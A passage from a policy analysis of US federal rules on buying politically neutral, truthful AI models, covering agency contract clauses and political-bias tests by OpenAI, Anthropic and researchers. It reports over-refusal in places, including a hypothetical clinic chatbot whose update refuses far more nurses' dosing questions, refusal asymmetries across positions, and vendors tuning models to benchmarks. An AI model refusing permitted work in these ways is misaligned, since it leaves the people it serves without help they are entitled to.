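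But the sentence requiring "neutral, nonpartisan tools" has no exception for disclosure, and a model that takes one side by default is partisan in any ordinary sense. The two sentences are easiest to reconcile if disclosure excuses particular judgments in a model that is otherwise even-handed. An agency could argue for buying the progressive model, but the case for rejecting it is stronger.

The ban applies only to developers, so it would not stop an agency from adding its own partisan system prompt, though other laws might.

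### What "neutral" means in hard cases

Neither the order nor the memorandum defines "neutral", so researchers who test for neutrality have had to supply definitions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit that used AI models to judge two online encyclopedias, gives an eight-part definition. Among other things, a neutral article covers significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, takes no side, separates fact from opinion and does not exaggerate fringe views. When the researchers removed this definition from the judges' instructions and repeated part of the test, 86 percent of the ratings did not change. The AI judges evidently apply a similar definition without being given one, but voters and contracting officers might not.

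A neutral model handles a question by a rule that does not depend on which party benefits. Neutrality is easy to confuse with accuracy, balance and silence. Suppose the caseworker asks whether work requirements raise employment among people who receive food assistance. An accurate answer reports what the studies found and how uncertain they are, a balanced answer gives supporters and opponents similar space, and a silent model declines to discuss the subject. Because this question is mostly about evidence, a neutral model's rule should lead it to the accurate answer, even if the evidence favors one party.

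This becomes harder to defend when one party disputes a settled fact. The evidence that human activity is warming the climate, for example, will please some voters more than others. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets out expert-written standards for grading models, treats false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a failure of neutrality. By that standard, the two federal principles do not conflict here, because a model that presents both positions as equally supported is neither truthful nor neutral. The conflict is harder to avoid under the Energy Department's clause, which prohibits default model answers that "disadvantage" any viewpoint, because a correct answer always disadvantages the viewpoint that is wrong.

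The order does not rank the principles, and developers have to guess which facts an official will regard as settled. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released alongside the order, recommended removing the terms misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks, according to R Street's *Trump’s Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*. A cautious developer might respond by making its model hedge where the evidence does not call for it, even though deleting a term does not dispute the science. The 2020 presidential election is a more awkward example because Joe Biden won it, but Donald Trump, who signed the order, maintains otherwise.

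Balance suits questions of value better. Whether abortion should be legal depends on moral commitments that evidence cannot settle, so a model can reasonably present the main positions and leave the choice to the user. But an answer can give each side equal space and still steer the reader, for instance by attributing one side's claims to "experts" and the other's to "critics". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* counts such uneven attribution as a subtler failure of neutrality. It also warns against using "nuance" as cover for a one-sided answer.

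People also disagree about which questions are open. For *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues asked models for opinions on statements based on the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they considered a direct answer best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date, presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question 17 percent of the time. The researchers thought this too cautious, but a government that regards some of those rights as contested might call it neutral.

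The order permits a model to write a one-sided partisan speech when a user asks for one, because the user has prompted the partisan judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* goes further, treating fulfilling such a request as neutral and refusing it as a failure. To be neutral, the model must write the opposing speech equally well when asked, since it could accept both requests but give one side its weakest arguments. An agency may still have good reason to tell its staff not to use the tool for this, because federal employees generally may not do campaign work on duty.

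Refusals can also be unfair in a way that only shows when they are compared with other responses. A model that declines to criticize a policy may look cautious, but if it praises the same policy on request, it has taken a side. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which tested models on political topics in several languages, found 2.86 refusals to argue against a position for every refusal to argue for one. This ratio does not show party bias, because the arguments against a gun ban and against a tax cut come from opposing political sides. To check for party bias, a buyer would have to sort the refusals by which party benefits and use closely matched requests. If one side's prompts included more threats or slurs, a model could refuse that side more often while applying the same rule to everyone.

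One complaint in the order is that a model refused to produce images of white people's achievements but fulfilled similar requests about other groups. The order's ban might not cover a similar refusal that arose by accident, because it applies only to judgments that developers encode intentionally.

### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible for any model. Moderate views are political positions too, and neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Saying nothing also isn't neutral, because inaction tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are partly hidden.

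They also give technical reasons. People choose the training data and rate the answers, and their biases carry over into the model. Models also produce answers partly by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a given conversation.

John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and held that no state could achieve neutral effects because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people believe. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites him in arguing that all three kinds of neutrality cannot hold at once. The executive order's ban on intentional judgments requires neutral aims. The Energy Department's clause forbids systematic favoritism in a model's answers, whatever the developer intended. Compliance with the clause is easier to test than neutral aims but harder to achieve.

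Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | Confusing, and the chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
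| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A label warns that an answer is slanted | The slanted answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and political sides alike | Answers can't adapt to the individual |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own views | It may reinforce the user's biases |
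| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Informed users may still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers and must know each model's slant |

Federal policy relies mostly on system transparency, through the order's disclosure option. This approach has a serious drawback, since Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. The government could also have tried neutrality through diversity by giving employees several models with different leanings. Agencies buy from several developers, but the order requires each model to be neutral on its own.

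Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reply in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep an information source trusted on both sides of a dispute. On this view, a model needs to give answers that people on both sides can accept, but it does not need to find a point outside politics.

Their definition starts from each side's approval of an answer, *s*₁ and *s*₂. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Suppose three answers win approval of 30 and 30 percent, 70 and 68 percent, and 85 and 40 percent from the two sides. The definition rules out the first, despite its equal approval, because both sides prefer the second. For the same reason, it would rule out a bland refusal that annoys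 both sides equally. The second answer then beats the third because its gap is smaller.

The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. On every issue, at least one AI answer earned high approval from both sides. The most successful type gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that people can reasonably disagree. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5 percent on average, and was less than 10 percent lower than approval of answers that simply took the participant's side.

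This weakens the impossibility argument in practice, but only for questions of value. The researchers deliberately excluded purely factual disputes, where an answer could please both sides and still be false. They also acknowledge that some people might prefer approval proportional to each side's size over equal approval, and choosing between the two is itself a political decision. Fisher and colleagues concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a rule does not depend on one idea of the good life being better than others.

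The more pressing question for a contractor is who decides whether a model is close enough to neutral. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because "political bias" and "truthfulness" are contestable, the order turns contracting into a way to discipline developers whose models engage with social identity toward progressive ends. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations raised a related objection when GSA put the principles into its draft clause, warning that undefined standards invite political misuse. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI was less worried by the order itself and called its text "pretty reasonable", according to Jewish World Review. He thought it would work out if officials focused on disclosure but would be a serious mistake if they turned to ideological pressure.

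### How agencies carry out the rule

The Energy Department's letter to its contracting officers is dated May 8, 2026, eight weeks after OMB's deadline for updating policies. It applies to purchases in which AI is a predominant function and comes with a mandatory clause that contractors must pass on to subcontractors at every tier. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

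The clause is stricter than the order. A model may not systematically favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, and the government need not show that the developer intended a slant. The only exception is when a user explicitly requests a perspective. The letter's definitions repeat the order's exception for judgments readily accessible to the user, but the clause omits it, so the openly progressive model would fail the Energy Department's requirements regardless of what its maker disclosed. To be paid, a contractor must comply with the principles as well as make the disclosures.

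If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must propose and carry out a remedy at its own expense, including "model or configuration adjustments". This wording allows retraining but does not require it. A contractor that does not fix the problem within a set period may lose payment for the affected work, have functions suspended, receive a poor performance record or lose the contract. The clause omits the cost of removing a rejected model, which the order required agencies to charge to the seller.

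The Pentagon's guidance came later and leaves more decisions to individual offices. In a memo dated October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplied three templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The first helps the office that needs the AI choose which disclosures to request, the second provides solicitation language telling sellers which documents to submit, and the third provides contract language. Military departments and commands may adapt the templates to the purchase and its level of risk, so two offices could buy the same model under rather different terms.

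Sellers do most of the testing under these rules. The Energy Department's clause requires contractors to run their own bias evaluations, including paired prompts where feasible, and to confirm each year that the system still complies. The government gets a summary if it asks for one. The clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes them. The letter recommends independent testing, but the clause does not require it.

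Hickok criticizes such self-assessment partly because companies can easily tune their systems to popular benchmarks. She notes that an earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI, but M-26-04 does not repeat that requirement for language models. She also cites the government's statement that USAi, its shared platform for AI models, has no guardrails beyond those the developers provide. Agencies have practical reasons to start with the seller's tests, since developers know their models best and many agencies lack the staff to run political evaluations. But an agency that cannot run such tests may also be unable to judge a summary of them.

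Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". Hickok had found no such repercussions by March 2026, and no agency appears to have announced since then that it ended a contract or withheld payment over the principles. Sellers may have satisfied the agencies or corrected problems privately during the period the rules allow, or nobody may have checked very closely.

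A simpler explanation is the timing of the contracts. Most leading developers had federal agreements before OMB issued its memorandum, and agencies have to amend existing agreements only where practicable. The agreement for Grok runs until about March 2027. Unless an agency amends or extends it sooner, it could operate without the new terms for most of the memorandum's two-year life.

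## Truthfulness and safeguards as contract duties in the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a clause for its government-wide contracts that could reach far more sellers than the Energy Department's, which binds only that department's suppliers. The clause is numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, after the GSA Acquisition Regulation, the agency's supplement to the general federal purchasing rules. GSA published one draft on March 6, 2026, a heavily revised one on June 17, and final language in late September. During these revisions, GSA changed the requirement that a model "must be truthful" into a promise about the seller's efforts.

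### From the March draft to the final text

GSA first attached the clause to a routine update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products and services. Vendors had two weeks to comment. After they asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and removed the clause from the update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

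GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), it asked for comments by August 3 and said it could proceed by formal rulemaking or by a deviation, which lets an agency depart from its published purchasing regulation without waiting for a new rule. GSA chose to start with the deviation.

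| Point | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a truthful, neutral model; DEI named as a dogma | Contractor must ensure both; DEI not named | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; no ban on partisan judgments |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | The same, but GSA must explain a finding of bias that it acts on | Automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
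| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Costs after termination for cause | Reasonable removal costs, with no cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix; contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25 percent of the affected order |
| Conflict with the seller's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Duties down the supply chain | Prime contractor answers for every AI provider | A separate clause for each of four roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |

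The license changed just as much. Under the March draft, the government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, a term close to the one the Pentagon was seeking from its own suppliers. The system also could not refuse work because of the seller's discretionary policies. GSA would have let the parties revise the paragraph containing both terms by agreement in each order, but not the paragraph on neutrality. A developer could therefore have negotiated to keep its usage policy, but not to relax the political requirements.

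Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) explains that the June draft dropped both terms. Under that draft, the government could use the model only for the work described in the contract or order, and only through features the seller offers commercially. Refusals are arguably part of the commercial product, so an agency would get them too. Neither Will's account of the final text nor Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) mentions a return of the March license.

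Removing that license also weakened the rule on precedence. The final clause still overrides any conflicting policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a later Wiley alert. But a usage policy conflicts with the clause only if it withholds something the clause gives the government. In March, the clause gave the government potentially every lawful use. Without the license, a developer's rule against, say, automated medical diagnosis is much less likely to conflict with the clause.

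### What a seller promises when it promises truth

A party to a contract can promise a result or an effort. A roofer who guarantees a dry attic breaches the contract if the roof leaks, however well he worked. If he promised only to work carefully, the owner has to show that he was careless.

Guaranteeing truthfulness is risky because even a very good language model sometimes states a falsehood. The June draft came close to requiring such a guarantee by making contractors "ensure" compliance. Jenner & Block warned that without the March draft's "commercial efforts" wording, a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its AI provider's usual practices. However, contractors had to ensure that the model was "developed and monitored" in accordance with the principles, so one wrong answer might not have been a breach.

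The final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to respond to requests for facts or analysis and to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. This duty no longer includes the word "truthful", although the government may still test for truthfulness. The clause also replaces "historical accuracy", a phrase that recalled the altered portraits in the executive order, with "accuracy".

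What counts as reasonable will depend on the contractor. A developer might be expected to test for factual errors before release and correct the serious ones, while a reseller can do little more than choose a good model and configure it well. Elsewhere the clause calls for "best efforts", for example in vetting subcontractors. American courts have not consistently distinguished "best" from "reasonable" efforts, although "best" sounds stricter.

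The duty to state uncertainty is harder to interpret. The sentence that begins "The Contractor must use reasonable efforts" ends with "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Taken literally, this requires the contractor to acknowledge the uncertainty, which makes little sense. In the March draft, the subject was the AI system. GSA probably meant a single duty, qualified throughout by "reasonable efforts". But a strict reader could treat the second "must" as a separate, absolute requirement, which a model would fail whenever it answered too confidently.

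Suppose a benefits caseworker asks for the current income limit for food assistance and the model gives last year's figure. The answer is false, but under the final clause the agency would still have to ask what the contractor had done to prevent the error, such as connecting the model to current tables or having it give the date of its information. If the caseworker asks whether work requirements raise employment, and the reliable studies disagree, the model should report the disagreement. A definite answer could still fail to meet the truthfulness duty, even if it matches the best study. If she asks for a speech for her director, the duty hardly applies, because she is not seeking facts or analysis.

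Jessica Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". GSA could not drop the principles entirely while the executive order and OMB's memorandum M-26-04 still bound federal agencies. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request. Because the clause no longer lists the principles, contractors have to look elsewhere for the standard their tests should apply.

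### Who asked for the changes

Contractors' main complaint was that the drafts made them responsible for models they did not build. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to federal agencies, argued that contractors who merely operate or integrate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The data-analysis company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of another company's "probabilistic" system. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule.

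The trade group BSA called the neutrality requirement infeasible and wanted the clause to cover only developers and those service providers that build custom systems for the government. Jenner & Block notes that the June draft had also listed the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways ideological content might enter a model. A company that only resells a model has no control over its training data.

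Makers and users of open-weight models had a different problem. Anyone can download these models, so a publisher may not know that a federal contractor is using its model. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) called the duties that the June draft passed to such publishers unworkable. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, warned that those duties would shut publishers of open-weight models out of federal work. It proposed that obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

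Civil society groups focused less on workability and more on politics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, wrote jointly that the "unbiased AI principles" were among their main concerns. Their reasons differed from those of the trade associations, but the same deletion addressed both sets of objections.

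GSA has not said which comments led to which changes, though some changes closely match what commenters requested. The final clause drops the June draft's four roles and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia suggested. It also no longer requires contractors to ensure neutrality. PSC had asked for a phased timetable, but the clause took effect about three weeks after GSA published it.

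BSA had asked GSA to widen the June draft's exception for common commercial products, such as word processors with a built-in language model, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause applies when the language model is a material feature of the purchase and processes government data. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. Ross Nodurft, who directs the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, acknowledged "many improvements" but told Will that several areas could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

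### Testing, notice and suspension

The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. According to Zava, contractors must make best efforts to provide tools for testing the live system as government staff use it. Demonstrating the model alone therefore doesn't meet the requirement.

The word "unsolicited" separates ideological content that a user requests from content that the model adds. If a user asks what structural racism means, the explanation is solicited, but if she asks for a summary of a housing statute, an added paragraph on structural racism or the dangers of big government is unsolicited. The consequences of a bad score are uncertain. In the drafts, unsolicited ideology could show that the contractor had broken the neutrality duty. The final clause lets the government test for the same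 content but doesn't plainly forbid it, so to terminate for cause, an agency would have to argue that the additions show a lack of reasonable effort toward objectivity.

Suspension requires no such argument. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem, which implied that a problem had to exist. The final clause drops that limit. An official who disliked a model's politics would find suspension much easier to use than termination for cause, and the vendor would have fewer grounds to contest it.

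Contractors must also notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. As Zava points out, the deadline runs from when the contractor identifies the change, so staff may have been using the altered model for weeks before the government learns of it.

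The contractor also decides first whether a change is material. A company that never measures political bias will not identify an increase, so it will have nothing to report. Unless the agency runs its own tests, the duty works best on contractors that monitor their models carefully.

In another provision, GSA asks for summaries of the steps an AI agent recorded while carrying out a task, including the sources it retrieved and which model handled the request. These summaries help a reviewer check an answer, but GSA concedes in the clause that a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". In the March draft, GSA had asked for a rationale for each choice of model and for documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters".

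### Which duties reach training

| Duty | What it can change | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts toward accuracy | Training, system prompt or the documents a model looks up | Developer for training; reseller for the rest |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | Post-training or system prompt | Developer or reseller |
| Government assessments | Nothing directly; they measure the deployed system | Agency, with the seller's tools |
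| Notice within seven days | What the buyer knows | Whoever detects the change |
| Access to a replacement model | The timing of a switch | Developer, sometimes through a reseller |
| Suspension and termination | The sale | Agency |

Only the first two duties could lead a developer to train a model differently, and a seller may be able to meet both through configuration. The June draft applied more directly to training, because its neutrality rule named training data and fine-tuning. The final text still uses the verb "train", but in softer wording about accuracy instead of politics.

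The data rules affect training more firmly, mostly by forbidding it. Both drafts barred vendors from training or improving models with government data, which includes the prompts staff type and the answers they receive. The March draft also classed GSA's benchmarks as government data, so a developer that received its test results could have used them to fix the government's system, but not to improve the model it sells to other customers.

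The final clause requires that when a contract ends, custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights", be permanently deleted unless the government directs otherwise in writing. A version made for an agency will therefore normally not outlast the contract. Its behavior would have a wider effect only if the developer chose to build that behavior into its main model, without the government's data.

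### A reseller, an update and more refusals

Suppose a federal clinic orders a $400,000 chatbot from a reseller under a GSA contract. Nurses use it to check drug interactions and maximum doses. The reseller wrote the system prompt, while the developer trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The developer then replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2, and the model goes from refusing 3 percent of the nurses' questions to refusing 15 percent.

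The clause applies because the model is a material feature of the purchase and the nurses' questions are government data. The reseller, as prime contractor, is responsible to the clinic for compliance and must pass the duties on to the developer, which operates the model and handles the questions. If the reseller had instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's publisher would not have handled government data, and the duties would have applied only to the reseller.

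Ideally the clinic would have tried version 4.2 in advance. Contractors must use reasonable efforts to offer a replacement alongside the old model for at least 15 days, or 30 for a major version. But when the developer controls the change of model, as it does here, Zava notes that the reseller only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access once the new model is available, so the clinic gets no warning if the developer gave none.

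It is less clear whether the reseller owes a seven-day notice. The update did not increase bias, it tightened the guardrails, and a refusal is not a false statement, so the only remaining ground for notice is degraded performance. The clinic would argue that a reference tool that declines five times as many questions performs worse, and the developer would reply that the answers it still gives are as good as ever. The clinic seems to have the better case, but the clause covers loosened safeguards much more plainly than over-refusal. The seven days might not begin until the nurses complain and the reseller investigates.

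Meanwhile, the clinic can run its own set of medical questions through the live system. If the test confirms the change, the clinic can argue that the reseller has broken the clause, an argument the drafts' wording did not offer. The March draft required the model to be truthful "in responding to" factual questions, which concerned the quality of a response. The final clause requires reasonable efforts to get the model "to respond" to them, and a question about a drug's maximum dose is factual. GSA may not have had refusals in mind when it changed the phrase.

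The reseller can't retrain the model, so its reasonable efforts might consist of stating in the system prompt that the users are nurses, asking the developer for a version meant for clinicians, or offering a different model. If it acts promptly, it has probably complied, even if the model still refuses some requests. If it concludes that it has materially violated the clause, it must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours.

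The March draft would have made the clinic's complaint simpler, because the clinic would have had to show only that the refusals came from the developer's discretionary policies. Even then, it could not have demanded retraining.

The clinic could suspend the chatbot that afternoon, but its nurses would then have to work without one. If the clinic terminated the contract for cause, the reseller would owe at most $100,000 toward the cost of removing the system. The developer's losses would depend on its own contract with the reseller. None of these steps would require the developer to change its training, though it might do so anyway if enough customers complained, probably including private hospitals.

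### The clause after October 2026

Contracting officers could use the final text as soon as GSA issued it, and its use became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. They may also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to apply the clause more broadly on November 6 through Refresh 34 of the Multiple Award Schedule. For an earlier refresh that GSA had expected to include the clause, the law firm Bradley (2026) wrote that each schedule holder would receive a contract modification and have 60 days to accept it or risk losing the contract. On the same terms, a modification sent on November 6 would give holders until January 5, 2027.

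On November 27, Zava still described the clause as a deviation with formal rulemaking to come, and did not mention the refresh. GSA has promised another public comment period as part of that rulemaking but has given no dates.

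## How political neutrality is measured, and whether models have changed

The GSA clause lets the government test a model for bias but does not name a test. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, noted the same gap in the administration's wider policy. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test within four months of the executive order. Outside researchers have since built other tests and run Anthropic's on newer models. The results disagree often enough that which model looks neutral can depend on the test a buyer chooses.

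### OpenAI's test: one answer at a time

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 9, 2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Some topics come from the major parties' platforms, such as immigration and energy independence, and others are cultural, such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on the southern border is about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt describes an invasion and the charged liberal one "racist border militarization". Under OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its facts, reasoning and coverage should stay the same.

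A version of GPT-5 grades every answer for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and amplifying the slant of the prompt.
- Personal political expression means giving political opinions as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for just one.
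- Political refusal means declining a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts.

OpenAI scores political bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The rubric is strict enough that even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to show what its Model Spec requires score above zero. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. That figure is a drop in the rubric score, so it doesn't mean that 30 percent fewer answers were biased.

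The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Bias usually took the form of a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation, and refusals were rare.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers would be higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 10 percent of the political ones. The test also excludes answers that draw on web search, and its detailed results cover only US English.

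### Anthropic's test: matched pairs

Anthropic published its paired-prompt test on November 13, 2025. It sends a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the two answers. The current version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including persuasion and humorous stories with a political point, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A Claude model grades the answers on three measures:

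- Even-handedness is whether the model engages with both requests in comparable depth and quality.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges other viewpoints.
- Refusals is whether the model declines the request.

In the first results, the even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic acknowledged at the time that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

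Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. Claude failed some pairs that GPT-5 passed, in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex or one side got a clearer and better-supported argument. Llama 4's low score therefore partly reflects Claude's reading of "even-handed", which was stricter than GPT-5's under the same instructions.

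### One pair of answers, several verdicts

Suppose one user asks a model for a persuasive essay in favor of work requirements for food assistance, and another asks for one against them. Both essays are 300 words long and make four arguments. The essay in favor says that supporters "claim" and "insist", and its last paragraph lists objections. The essay against says that research "shows" and includes no objections.

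OpenAI's method grades each essay alone, while Anthropic's compares the two. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which looks for slant that a reader can see only by comparing both answers. Its sentiment measure compares the rhetoric of the two answers using a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging one side's facts more heavily. Its helpfulness measure rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. The method normally pairs opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, but its measures can also be applied to the two essays.

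| Measure | Likely verdict on the two essays |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, five kinds of bias | Close to zero: each user asked for one side, and the model neither refused nor gave its own opinion |
| Anthropic, even-handedness | Pass or fail, depending on how much the grader minds the weaker wording |
| Anthropic, opposing perspectives | One essay of the two |
| Anthropic, refusals | None |
| Phan and colleagues, sentiment | Biased against work requirements |
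| Phan and colleagues, helpfulness | Full marks for the essay against, perhaps half for the essay in favor |

If the model had politely declined to write either essay, OpenAI's grader would mark down both answers as political refusals. Under the version of Anthropic's rubric that *Clash of Languages* used, two matching refusals count as symmetric, so the pair would pass on even-handedness and fail only on the refusal measure. An agency that asked a seller for only the even-handedness score could therefore buy a model that refuses to write for either party.

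None of these measures tests whether the research cited in the essays exists. They assess neutrality, the executive order's second principle, but hardly assess truth-seeking, its first.

### What readers and forced choices show

Another approach is to ask the public. Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed about the direction of the slant. Respondents rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A short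 instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

This method suits a buyer whose aim is public trust. Its weakness is that readers can perceive a slant in an accurate answer, and the researchers advise against using perception as the only criterion. A developer that trained only for these ratings might end up with a model that softens inconvenient facts.

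Phan and colleagues made models choose repeatedly between pairs of US policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with simulated versions of American politicians. The simulated Joe Biden scored −9.4 and the simulated Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. Yet when the same researchers ran Anthropic's even-handedness test, GPT-5.5 scored 90 percent. A model can evidently help both sides about equally and still pick mostly Democratic policies when forced to choose. It is unclear whether this breaches a neutrality clause, since few government users will force such a choice.

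Evaluations of Grok's political leaning can reach opposite conclusions. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites one that places Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another that rates it the only right-leaning model of eight.

### Scores for newer models

The 2025 scores are for models that their makers have since replaced. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the new model scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gains came on requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests to convince the user of one. With the consumer app's system prompt, which includes an instruction on even-handedness, the new model scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

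Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 much more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views. The company keeps revising the test and warns that the revisions change older models' results, so the figures of 94 percent in 2025 and 98.3 percent in 2026 are not directly comparable.

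Phan and colleagues ran the public version of the same test on models from several developers in the first half of 2026:

| Developer | Anthropic's results, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |

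The change of grader may explain some of the small drops. Grok's drop is far too large to explain this way, because the other three models stayed near 90 percent under the new grader.

A separate study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), also found that Grok had changed. It used scripted conversations about abortion in which the user had a liberal or a conservative identity. In February 2026, Grok 3 adjusted its answers toward both kinds of user. By July, Grok 4.3 adjusted its answers only toward conservatives, and it refused to answer them less often than Grok 3 had. An average that counts refusals as neutral hides the change. The study can't establish whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the Grok 3 tests because that model is no longer available. Neither developer's test would reliably detect this behavior, because their prompts don't come from users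 who have described their politics earlier in the conversation.

Phan and colleagues also scored many older models on their two measures. The next table compares the newest model they tested from each developer with that developer's last model released by mid-August 2025, which was too soon for the July order to have had much effect on training.

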